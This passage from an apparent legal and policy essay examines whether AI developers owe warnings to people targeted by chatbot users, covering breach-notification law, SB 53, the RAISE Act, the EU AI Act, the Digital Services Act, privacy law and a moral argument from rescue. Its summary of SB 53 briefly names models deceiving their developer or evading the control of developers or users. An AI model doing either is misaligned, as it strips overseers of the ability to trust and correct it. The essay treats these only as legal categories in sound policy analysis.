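Some of the rules for delivering these notices would also suit a developer's warnings. If the thief has the login to an email account that the business provides, the business must not send the notice to that account. If it lacks enough contact details for the people affected, it can email those whose addresses it has, post a notice on its website for 30 days and inform statewide media.

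### The European rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate thresholds for telling the authorities and telling members of the public about a personal data breach. Article 33 requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to notify its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. The controller must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and give reasons if it takes longer. A "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay.

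Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well, but only if the risk to them is high, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. The controller doesn't have to tell them if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable, or if steps it has taken since the breach have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

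The GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person, so it would cover the list of party supporters. The risk to them would probably be high in a country where people lose their jobs or worse over their politics. Article 34 has no rule on delaying notification at the request of the police. But early disclosure can hamper an investigation, according to the regulation's preamble, and Article 23 allows member states to pass laws that restrict the duty to notify in order to protect criminal investigations.

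### The developer knows but has no duty

Suppose a user is copying a retailer's customer database with the help of a model. The retailer must notify its customers, but its deadlines of 30 days in California and 72 hours in Europe start only when it discovers the breach, which could take months if the intruder is careful. The developer already knows, but it owes no notice to the retailer, the customers or a regulator because it neither owns the database nor keeps it on the retailer's behalf.

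Lawmakers wrote these rules for companies that lose data people have entrusted to them. The rules do not require notification from an outsider who sees the theft, such as an AI developer or a security researcher who finds the records for sale on a criminal forum.

A voluntary warning from the developer could still have a large legal effect. California's deadline runs from "discovery or notification", and a message showing which password the intruder is using would presumably start it. The retailer would then have to tell its customers. By warning one company, the developer could therefore inform perhaps millions of people it could not have contacted itself. Breach notices seem to prevent only a small share of identity theft, but that is better than customers hearing nothing. Some companies won't welcome a warning, since the notices it triggers are expensive and embarrassing.

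Many targets get no warning under breach laws even when everyone complies. Spies who steal a chemical company's designs may not touch any personal data. A security service can compile a dossier on a dissident from public posts without breaking into any system. A romance scammer's victim hands over money and personal details voluntarily, and a man who plans to kill his former wife may already have all the data about her that he needs.

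### Stolen records uploaded to a model

Now suppose the hacker uploads a spreadsheet with the names and social security numbers of 10,000 of the retailer's Californian customers, and asks the model which of them are worth extorting. The developer stores the file for 30 days, and its staff review the session and recognise the customers as the retailer's. This case is invented but realistic, since the criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations in 2025 had Claude work out how to make money from it.

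California's rule for businesses that keep other people's data seems at first to require a warning. The developer has a copy of personal information that it does not own, and it knows that an unauthorised person has acquired that information. If the developer "maintains" the information under the statute, it must immediately notify the owner, which would give the retailer, as owner, the warning it needs.

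The developer's best argument that it owes no notice is the statute's definition of a breach, which covers the unauthorised acquisition of data that compromises information "maintained by the individual or business". This most naturally means that the thief must take the information from the business that owes the notice, or from a system that business is responsible for. Here the thief took it from the retailer and then brought a copy to the developer, whose own security never failed.

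The definition doesn't specify where or when the thief must acquire the information, and the developer's system may release it again. Suppose an accomplice logs in the next day and downloads the model's list of the richest customers. The accomplice has no right to the information, and the developer was storing it when the accomplice acquired it. This is probably the best argument for a duty under the current text. The developer would reply that the customers had already lost their privacy when the hacker stole the data from the retailer, and that its system gave an account's contents only to someone with the password.

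Courts do not appear to have ruled on the point, but a court would probably side with the developer. Otherwise, any email or cloud storage provider that learned of a stolen file in a customer's account would have to notify the file's owner. People who collect leaked databases so that the public can search them for their own data might have the same duty. The legislature could have imposed such a duty, but it would be surprising if it had done so through the definition of a breach.

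Under the GDPR, whether a developer must give a warning depends on its role. Developers generally act as controllers for consumer chatbots and as processors for business customers. A processor must report a breach to its controller. If a hacker uses a business account, the hacker decides what to do with the stolen data and is therefore the controller, so the rule would require the developer to notify the hacker.

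The GDPR's duty to report a breach to the authority seems to apply only to an organisation whose own data or systems were involved, because Article 33 requires the controller to describe what it is doing to deal with the breach. One could argue that the duty also covers a developer that is a controller and learns of a breach elsewhere, since the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss or disclosure of personal data, without specifying whose security.

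The people in the file have a better argument for a warning under Article 14 of the GDPR, which doesn't depend on a breach. A controller that obtains someone's personal data from another source must tell that person what it holds and where it came from, normally within a month. Read literally, this would entitle every customer in the spreadsheet to a message from the developer. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and nobody expects an AI company to write to everyone its users mention. The exception is less convincing once staff have isolated one stolen file that contains the victims' email addresses. Requiring a warning on this basis would still be a novel use of Article 14, and a developer could object that a notice might interfere with its efforts to stop the crime.

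If someone breaks into the developer's own systems and takes the spreadsheet, the developer owes notices like any other company that loses data. In California it would have to tell the retailer, if it could work out whose file it was. If the developer keeps no copy, as under a zero retention agreement, it is hard to argue that it maintains the information. Ordinarily, the developer keeps conversations for a few weeks to detect misuse, and nobody knows for certain whether that creates a duty to the owner of stolen data that happens to be in them.

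### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A murder plot or a hacked retailer would almost never qualify as such an incident.

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a thief stole a model's trained parameters or because the developer lost control of the model. It also counts if a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Otherwise there must be harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also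 have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, because a person carried it out. A man's plan to kill his former wife would not qualify either, however much the model helped him. A hacker who directs a model step by step is overseeing it, so the attack falls outside the definition. If he let the model run unsupervised, the attack could qualify, but only if it did more than $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously hurt more than 50 people. A collapse in the victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the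 bill.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a user's threat does not trigger it, even if the user plans to act the next day.

Targets are unlikely to learn much from these reports. The state may pass them to other parts of government, including federal agencies, but has no duty to pass them to anyone who was harmed. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a company that suspects it was a target can't use one to obtain them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

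New York's version, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, though the governor signed the final text in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On November 10, the state opened a portal where large developers must register, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

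RAISE uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, so it leaves out the same targets. The main difference is that a developer must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. As under SB 53, a 24-hour rule applies to imminent danger, and the reports are exempt from public-records law.

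Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty, paid to the state, of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Act gives victims no right to sue over a violation, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. The families of people hurt by a user could therefore still sue for negligence in New York, but they couldn't base a claim on a missing incident report alone.

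The new office can issue regulations, including further requirements to report or publish information after an incident. In principle, it could use these to get more information to victims, but a rule about critical safety incidents would not help someone whose case doesn't qualify as one. Illinois's own law on the most powerful models takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

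### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. "Indirectly" could cover a killing that a person planned with a chatbot's help, although a developer might dispute that the chatbot contributed to it.

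Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

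Article 73 sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most systems. This makes little difference to the targets discussed here, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

Both articles require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer that discovers a user's plan to kill someone has no serious incident to report until the user hurts somebody, and by then it is too late for a warning to help that victim. A report about a hacked power company could help other power companies if the authorities pass on the details, but the AI Act does not require anyone to tell those companies.

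### Threats to life under the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring action before anyone is hurt. It has applied to all hosting services in the EU since February 2024. A service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also give them all the relevant information it has.

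The service reports to the authorities in the country where the crime may happen, or where the suspect or the victim lives or is located. If it can't tell which country that is, it can report to Europol, the EU's police agency, or to the authorities in the country where it is based.

Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Hosting means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT stores uploaded files and past conversations so that users can return to them, and a threat typed by a user is clearly information the user provided. But a developer can argue that people use a chatbot to get answers, and that it stores their messages only as part of producing those answers. The argument for hosting is stronger for saved chats and files than for a temporary chat that the service soon deletes, and strongest for a conversation that the user publishes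 through a shared link. If regulators classified ChatGPT's search function as a search engine, that would not settle whether Article 18 applies, because the article covers only hosting.

If Article 18 does apply, a developer has less freedom than OpenAI assumes in its policy. A suspicion can be much weaker than the "imminent and credible" risk in that policy, and the crime need not be imminent. It is less clear whether an automated flag alone makes a company "aware". The act does not require general monitoring and, according to its preamble, gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

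Article 18 requires a report to the police but not a warning to the target, even when the developer thinks a private warning would be safer for everyone.

Still, a report in Europe may be more likely to reach the target than one in the United States. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes. British police now give people formal notices of such threats, known as Osman warnings. Article 18 doesn't apply in Britain, which has left the EU, but the court's ruling is relevant in every EU country. American police usually have no comparable duty, and the campus police in *Tarasoff* had none.

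### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline. They must do so as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. Services may report such crimes when they appear to be planned or imminent, but do not have to. The law doesn't require them to search for any of this.

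The duty can apply when the target is someone the user knows. If a teenager uploads a photograph of a 15-year-old classmate and has a model turn it into a sexually explicit image, the law treats the result as abuse material because it shows an identifiable child. The centre passes reports to the police, who may trace the family. But section 2258A does not require the developer, the centre or the police to tell the child or her parents. No equivalent reporting duty applies when someone uses an adult's photograph in the same way.

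It is also slightly uncertain whether the law covers chatbots, although OpenAI makes reports anyway. The law applies to the same two categories of service as the Stored Communications Act, and OpenAI failed to show in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

### The laws compared

In this table, "target" includes people whose personal data a hacker has stolen.

| Law | Who reports | To whom, and when | About what | Is the target told? |
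|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 1798.82 | The business that owns or licenses the data | People affected, within 30 days | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | Yes, once the business knows |
| California Civil Code 1798.82 | A business that keeps data for someone else | The data's owner, immediately | The same | The owner is, and must then tell the people affected |
| GDPR Article 33 | The controller | Data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible | A personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | No |
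| GDPR Article 34 | The controller | People affected, without undue delay | A breach that puts them at high risk | Yes, once the controller knows |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Critical safety incidents | No |
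| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, without undue delay | Serious incidents | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services, possibly including chatbots | Police or judicial authorities, promptly | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Only if the authorities decide to |
| US Code, title 18, section 2258A | Online services | CyberTipline, as soon as reasonably possible | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement | Only if the authorities decide to |

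## What does a duty to warn cost users in privacy?

A duty to warn would require developers' staff to read more of what users write and would reveal more to people outside the company, though it need not add to the automated scanning that developers already do. How much privacy users lose depends mostly on what the warning contains. A company can cancel a stolen password without knowing who stole it, but someone whose life is in danger may need the user's name. In the United States, the main law on the privacy of electronic messages seems to let a developer show a death threat to the police but not to the person threatened.

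### Scanning, reading and telling

Developers already use software to scan most conversations. A duty to warn only of dangers their staff had discovered would not require more scanning. Extending it to dangers they should have discovered would, because targets could then sue over threats the software missed.

Staff would have to read more under either version. A reviewer can ban a hacker after seeing just enough to be sure the user broke the rules. To warn the victim, the reviewer would also have to work out who that is, which could mean reading weeks of messages and searching the web for a woman the user calls "Jess". Much of that material would be about her, including where she works and when she goes home. She would probably accept the intrusion in return for a warning, but nobody can ask her before it happens.

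Telling an outsider is a different kind of intrusion. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves. Changing any of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. Although the paper applies the theory only to police referrals, it is just as useful for warnings. Unlike a target, police can arrest the user, but they have to follow rules about evidence and records. A target can post the warning online or send it to the user's employer.

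Users currently have little idea what to expect. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies. No company said it tells users after reporting them, and only OpenAI said a person decides whether to report. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to risks of harm to others, but its privacy policy lets it share data with governments for more reasons, including to protect property. A duty with published limits could therefore make disclosures more predictable, even if they became more common.

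In a Florida case, all three intrusions happened within days. Constantin (2026), in *You are never truly anonymous*, reports that a woman allegedly told Claude on September 26, 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them and reported them to law enforcement, and deputies arrested her at home. By September 30 she faced a felony charge. She said she used AI like a diary. The target learned of the threat only because it was a police force, whereas a private citizen would have depended on the police to pass it on.

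### What American law lets a developer tell a target

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose. Its emergency exception lets a company disclose the contents of messages "to a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay (FindLaw). The Act has no matching exception for telling the person in danger.

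The rules for account records, such as a user's name and email address, are much looser for private recipients. A company may give these records to "any person other than a governmental entity" even when there is no emergency.

| Information | To the police | To the target |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | Allowed in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury | No emergency exception |
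| Account records | Allowed in the same kind of emergency | Allowed |

Taken literally, the Act would allow a developer to tell a woman the name of the man who is threatening her but not what he wrote. Even a paraphrase such as "A user has talked about hurting you" would probably not solve the problem, because the contents of a message include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Doctors have more freedom because, as Cheon and colleagues note, the American privacy rules for health care let them disclose information to anyone reasonably able to reduce a serious threat, including its target.

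Most hacks don't endanger anyone's life, so the emergency exception usually wouldn't cover even a report to the police, and a developer would need another exception to disclose a hack. One lets companies give the police messages obtained "inadvertently" that appear to concern a crime, but that is hard to claim if the developer was scanning for them. Another allows disclosures necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. A developer could argue that warning victims helps it stop criminals from abusing its service, though that argument is less convincing once the developer has closed the criminal's account.

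The Act also allows disclosure with the user's consent. Developers could argue that users consented by accepting terms that mention sharing data to prevent harm, but a court might require clearer consent than a clause few people read. A separate 2015 cybersecurity law gives developers better support, because it lets companies share technical signs of an attack with each other despite other laws, as long as they remove unrelated personal information. Congress set that law to expire in 2025 and then extended it temporarily more than once, so developers would need to check that it was still in force.

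It is also unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and a chatbot works the same way. A federal agent relied on the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have reused a template written for email.

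However, a Californian appeal court ruled in a murder case involving Snap and Meta that the Act does not cover companies that can use their customers' data for their own business, according to the opinion published by California Courts. The digital-rights group EFF asked the state's Supreme Court to overturn the decision. If the appeal court was right, a developer that trains its models on consumers' chats might be free to tell a target what a user wrote, unless its own promises or state law prevented it. The Act might still bar disclosure by a developer that promised a business customer not to use its data, so users would have less legal protection the more a company used their conversations.

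While the law remains uncertain, the safest course for a developer in a life-threatening case is to tell the police and let them warn the target. This shows the state more of the conversation than a short private warning would reveal, which is a strange result for a privacy law. Congress could fix this by adding an exception that lets developers warn the person in danger directly.

### European and Canadian grounds for disclosure

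The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, so a developer in Europe needs one for scanning and reading as well as for a warning. Article 6 offers three that could fit. A company may use data to protect someone's "vital interests", which suits warnings about a threat to life and doesn't restrict the company to telling only the authorities. It may also rely on its own or someone else's "legitimate interests" unless the user's interests outweigh them, which suits warnings about a stolen password. If a country enacted a duty to warn, developers could rely on that legal obligation.

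Stricter rules apply to data about health, politics, religion and sex life. For these, a company can rely on vital interests only if the person concerned is incapable of consenting. Article 10 also restricts what private companies may do with data about criminal offences. A developer might therefore break these rules by telling a woman that her former husband was mentally ill and planning a murder, but comply by giving her only his name and advising her to contact the police. A message that gave no clue to the user's identity might contain none of his personal data.

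Canada's federal privacy statute, PIPEDA, is more favourable to targets than the American Act. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has already applied it to OpenAI, finding in 2026 that the company had collected training data too broadly. The statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent to a person, possibly the target, who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But the company must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. If OpenAI warned a woman that her former husband was planning to kill her, it would also have to write to him about the disclosure.

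A developer could avoid sending that letter by reporting the suspected crime to the police, which a separate exception allows. Another exception lets a company share information with an organisation such as a bank to prevent fraud, which would help warn someone caught in a romance scam. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's privacy commissioner told Global News that the country could protect people from imminent harm while respecting privacy and using "appropriate thresholds".

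### When scanning becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies. A developer that scans conversations for its own reasons can report what it finds without raising a constitutional problem. If the government makes it scan, a court may treat the developer as an agent of the state and its scanning as a government search.

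Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, wants lawmakers to require chatbot companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do. Yahoo's security chief, Sean Zadig, told the New York Times that such a requirement could turn companies into government agents and their investigations into unconstitutional searches, in an article reprinted by The Star as *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026).

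Zadig's worry applies more strongly to a duty to search than to a duty to report. The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material doesn't require companies to look for it, and courts have generally declined to treat companies that choose to look as government agents. A duty to warn about dangers that staff have already found could work the same way. The risk would be much greater if a law required developers to scan every conversation for threats.

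The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's searches when the government encourages them but does not require them. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug tests for railway workers. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. The court applied the Fourth Amendment to the optional tests as well as the required ones, then upheld both as reasonable because the workers had safety-critical jobs in a heavily regulated industry. That justification would be hard to extend to everyone who asks a chatbot for advice.

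If a court did rule that the scanning was an unconstitutional search, it could exclude the conversation from a criminal trial, and a dangerous user might go free. The ruling would have less effect on a private warning, because the target doesn't need evidence that a court will accept. The scanning could still violate users' rights even if no message reached the police.

In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open four images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them. A developer that forwarded flagged messages without reading them could therefore cause trouble for prosecutors. Having staff read the messages first would let police examine them at once, but it would invade users' privacy more.

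### How much a warning can leave out

In the earlier example of a hacker copying a retailer's customer database, the developer could send the retailer this message: "Since Tuesday, someone has been using your warehouse manager's password to copy customer records. Cancel it, and check for an administrator account created that night." The message doesn't reveal who the hacker is, where he lives or what else he has discussed with the model. The retailer can act on it within minutes, and if the police later want the hacker's identity, they can get a warrant. The message exposes the warehouse manager most, because the retailer may blame them for losing the password.

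Suppose a man writes for weeks that he will kill his former girlfriend outside her office. A message telling her only that "someone may be planning to hurt you" would frighten her without telling her whom to avoid. She might ask him for help. She couldn't seek a protective order against an unknown person or give her office's security staff a photograph. If she had his name, she could do both without seeing what he wrote.

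The developer could first ask the intended victim whether she is afraid of anyone. If she names the user, the developer would only have to confirm it, which is still a disclosure but a smaller one than naming him. She may not be able to name him, though. According to TechSpot, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported for planning to kill his ex-girlfriend had sent her anonymous messages. She suspected him anyway, but another woman might not have known who sent them.

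A mistaken warning worries the target. If it names the user, it can also ruin the user's relationship with her, and the developer can't take the name back. The developer should therefore be surer of the danger before naming the user than before telling the target to be careful. In the most urgent cases, it may have to do both at the same time.

Targets may also want the conversations themselves. The stalking victim who is suing OpenAI says in her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the company failed to give prosecutors the chat logs that "could have kept him confined". But she doesn't need a copy for that purpose, because prosecutors can obtain the logs with a warrant, and a judge can then decide how much of them to use.

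### The civil-liberties objection and what deters users

Civil-liberties groups fear that a duty to warn would make developers monitor all their users to catch a few. The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls chat logs a tempting target for law enforcement and wants the government to need a warrant to obtain them. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that mandatory police reporting would encourage surveillance by companies and could expose users to investigation over private remarks. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) adds that the same standard would presumably spread to email, text messages and cloud storage. Instead of mandatory reporting, he would make companies publish their reporting thresholds and the number of reports they make each year.

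Canadian groups have raised similar objections since Tumbler Ridge. JCCF, a legal charity, warns that proposals to regulate AI could bring private conversations under state surveillance (JCCF, 2026). It argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more and report more to the police. This is a fair prediction about any law that punishes companies for staying silent but not for reporting too much.

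These objections are mainly about scanning and police reports. They are weaker against a short private warning such as "cancel this password", which gives the government no information. They are somewhat stronger against warnings about violence in the United States, where the Stored Communications Act pushes developers to send such warnings through the police.

EFF also predicts that people will stop asking chatbots for help if they expect someone else to read their questions. One of its examples is a person who asks how to escape an abusive relationship. Such a person might also write in anger that she wishes her partner were dead. If a developer mistook this for a plan and warned her violent partner, he could learn that she was preparing to leave. Reviewers would need to look for signs that the supposed target is the dangerous one.

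A duty to warn could affect many people who seek help from chatbots. More Americans may turn to ChatGPT for mental health support than to any other single provider, according to survey data cited in *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*. But nobody seems to have measured whether police referrals, let alone warnings to targets, make people less willing to seek help.

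The closest evidence comes from other settings. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013, fewer people viewed privacy-sensitive articles on Wikipedia, and people searched less for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. They also cite a study in which fear of coercive intervention led people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. This study is closer to the behaviour at issue, but it concerns self-harm, which need not fall under a duty to warn targets.

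*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) is a study of women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information. Six participants recognised that the government could subpoena their conversations but used chatbots anyway, so awareness of a risk doesn't necessarily keep people away. The study could not show how many other women had stayed away, because it included only chatbot users.

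Developers already scan conversations and call the police, so some users may be holding back even without a duty to warn. How much more a duty would deter them would depend on how often warnings were issued and how much publicity mistaken ones received. The added effect would probably be small for hacking, since few people in distress would worry that a chatbot company might report a stolen password. It could be larger for violence, because an anxious person may not trust a company to distinguish a thought from a plan.

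### Confidentiality like a therapist's

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI deserve much stronger protection. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), he compared them to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In a podcast interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *Here's why you shouldn't use ChatGPT as your therapist*, he pointed out that people use ChatGPT as a therapist, but that a court could force OpenAI to hand over what they wrote.

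*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) recounts how, in December 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The chats were de-identified, so the order was less intrusive for each user than a police referral, but it affected far more people who had done nothing to attract attention.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded to Altman's comparison by saying that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has "an obligation to warn them". Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes him wondering whether the same obligation might suit a chatbot that someone uses in place of a therapist.

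Calo's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats confidentiality as a reason never to warn, but it doesn't address Altman's complaint about courts. The two proposals are compatible, because a law could keep chats out of divorce and copyright cases while allowing developers to disclose a threat to someone's life. According to CADE Project, OpenAI's summary of its approach allows human review of threats to life, so Altman's own position has a similar exception.

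The comparison with therapy also fits only some users. A person who describes their marriage to ChatGPT every night may reasonably expect something like a therapist's discretion. It would be hard to defend a rule that gave equal protection to a hacker who gives Claude a list of stolen passwords, because the hacker is not confiding in anyone.

### The incentive to look away

A duty that depends on what a developer knows can reward it for knowing less, an incentive that worries Lior. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each have 100 dangerous users, and that the duty begins once staff have reviewed a case. The first reviews 70 of its users, warns 60 targets and wrongly dismisses the other 10 cases. If each mistake costs $5 million in court, it owes $50 million. The second reviews nobody, so it warns nobody and owes nothing.

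Developers have other reasons to look for misuse. Hackers and stalkers who use a company's models damage its reputation, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over dangers they say it ignored. Anthropic lengthened its retention of some business data to catch misuse, although its customers objected. But a company can also find respectable reasons not to look. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, launched in May 2026, in which Meta's AI processes conversations inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. This protects users from hackers, lawyers and the police, but it also prevents Meta from noticing when someone is planning a murder.

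Courts might still hold a company liable for wilful blindness, as Lior expects. The case for liability is stronger when a company avoids learning about a particular danger, for example by telling staff not to open an account that its software has flagged 30 times, than when it knows only that some of its users must be dangerous. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that eBay's general knowledge that fake Tiffany jewellery was being sold on its site was not enough to make it liable, but that deliberately ignoring particular fakes could be. A court that took this approach would hold the company that ignored its flags liable, but probably not Meta, whose system never produces any.

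Lawmakers could close that gap with a separate duty to monitor, which would make the second developer liable for refusing to look. But this would reduce everyone's privacy the most, including that of people whose employers have paid for zero data retention, and it would raise the most serious form of the Fourth Amendment problem. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor on hosting services, which may include chatbots.

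A safe harbour would make looking less risky without making it profitable. If the first developer followed set steps in good faith, it would owe nothing for its 10 mistakes. The second developer would also owe nothing, and would save the cost of the reviewers. Lawmakers could add a reward for companies that scan, such as protection from other lawsuits. But if the reward were so large that no company could realistically refuse it, a court might see the same kind of government encouragement as in the railway case.

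A narrower rule would require staff to examine the most serious flags that a developer's software already produces, make the developer liable if it ignored them, and protect it if it examined them carefully but made an honest mistake. This would add human reading but no new scanning. A developer could respond by making its software less sensitive, so outsiders would need to monitor the number of flags for sudden drops. The rule would still not cover a developer that had never scanned.

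## Is there a moral duty to warn, whatever the law says?

A developer that has good reason to believe a user will seriously harm someone has a moral duty to warn the target, provided the warning is likely to help and giving it would place little burden on the developer. It has this duty even if its model refused to assist the user. If the model did assist, the developer owes the target more effort and should accept burdens that would excuse a bystander from giving a warning.

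The law is a poor guide here because it permits conduct that almost everyone condemns. In July 2017 five teenagers in Florida filmed Jamel Dunn drowning in a pond and laughed while he screamed for help. None of them called 911. Prosecutors did not charge them with failing to help because Florida had no law that required it (Hunt, *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing “Bad Samaritans”*). Most European legal systems require bystanders to help someone in grave danger when they can do so easily, according to Kleinig (1986), *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*. Bachar (2024) argues that American tort law should require people who know of a planned wrong to warn the victim, either as a general rule or by extending its exceptions for special relationships.

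### The argument from rescue

The simplest argument treats the developer as a bystander.

1. A user threatens serious harm to an identifiable person or organisation.
2. The developer knows about it.
3. The developer can warn the target at little cost to itself or anyone else.
4. Nobody else is likely to warn the target in time.
5. It is wrong not to prevent something very bad when you can do so at little cost.
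6. Therefore it is wrong for the developer not to warn the target.

The fifth premise comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1971 that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer believed that we should prevent bad things unless we would have to sacrifice something comparably important, which could require people in rich countries to give away most of what they have. The argument for warnings needs only a much weaker principle. T. M. Scanlon's principle of rescue requires only a slight or perhaps moderate sacrifice, and Barry (2012) defends a similar limit in *How Much for the Child?* A phone call to a hospital is a slight sacrifice by any of these standards. Singer also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital is in San Francisco or Lyon.

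Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, argued that a particular person in danger has a right to an easy rescue, but that people whom the rescuer can't pick out, such as the distant poor, don't. On this view, a woman whose former husband names her in his plans could justly complain that the developer had wronged her by staying silent. According to *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), Feinberg concluded that the criminal law may punish a bystander who could easily rescue a stranger in serious danger and doesn't. Hunt doubts that the line between particular people and everyone else matters morally. It still matters in practice for warnings, because a developer has to know whom to warn.

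The second premise is too strict. By Kleinig's definition, letting something happen requires knowing that the harm is likely. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real doesn't know that harm is likely. But someone who sees something in a pond that could be a child's head or a ball should still go and look. The premise should therefore require only a risk large enough to justify a warning.

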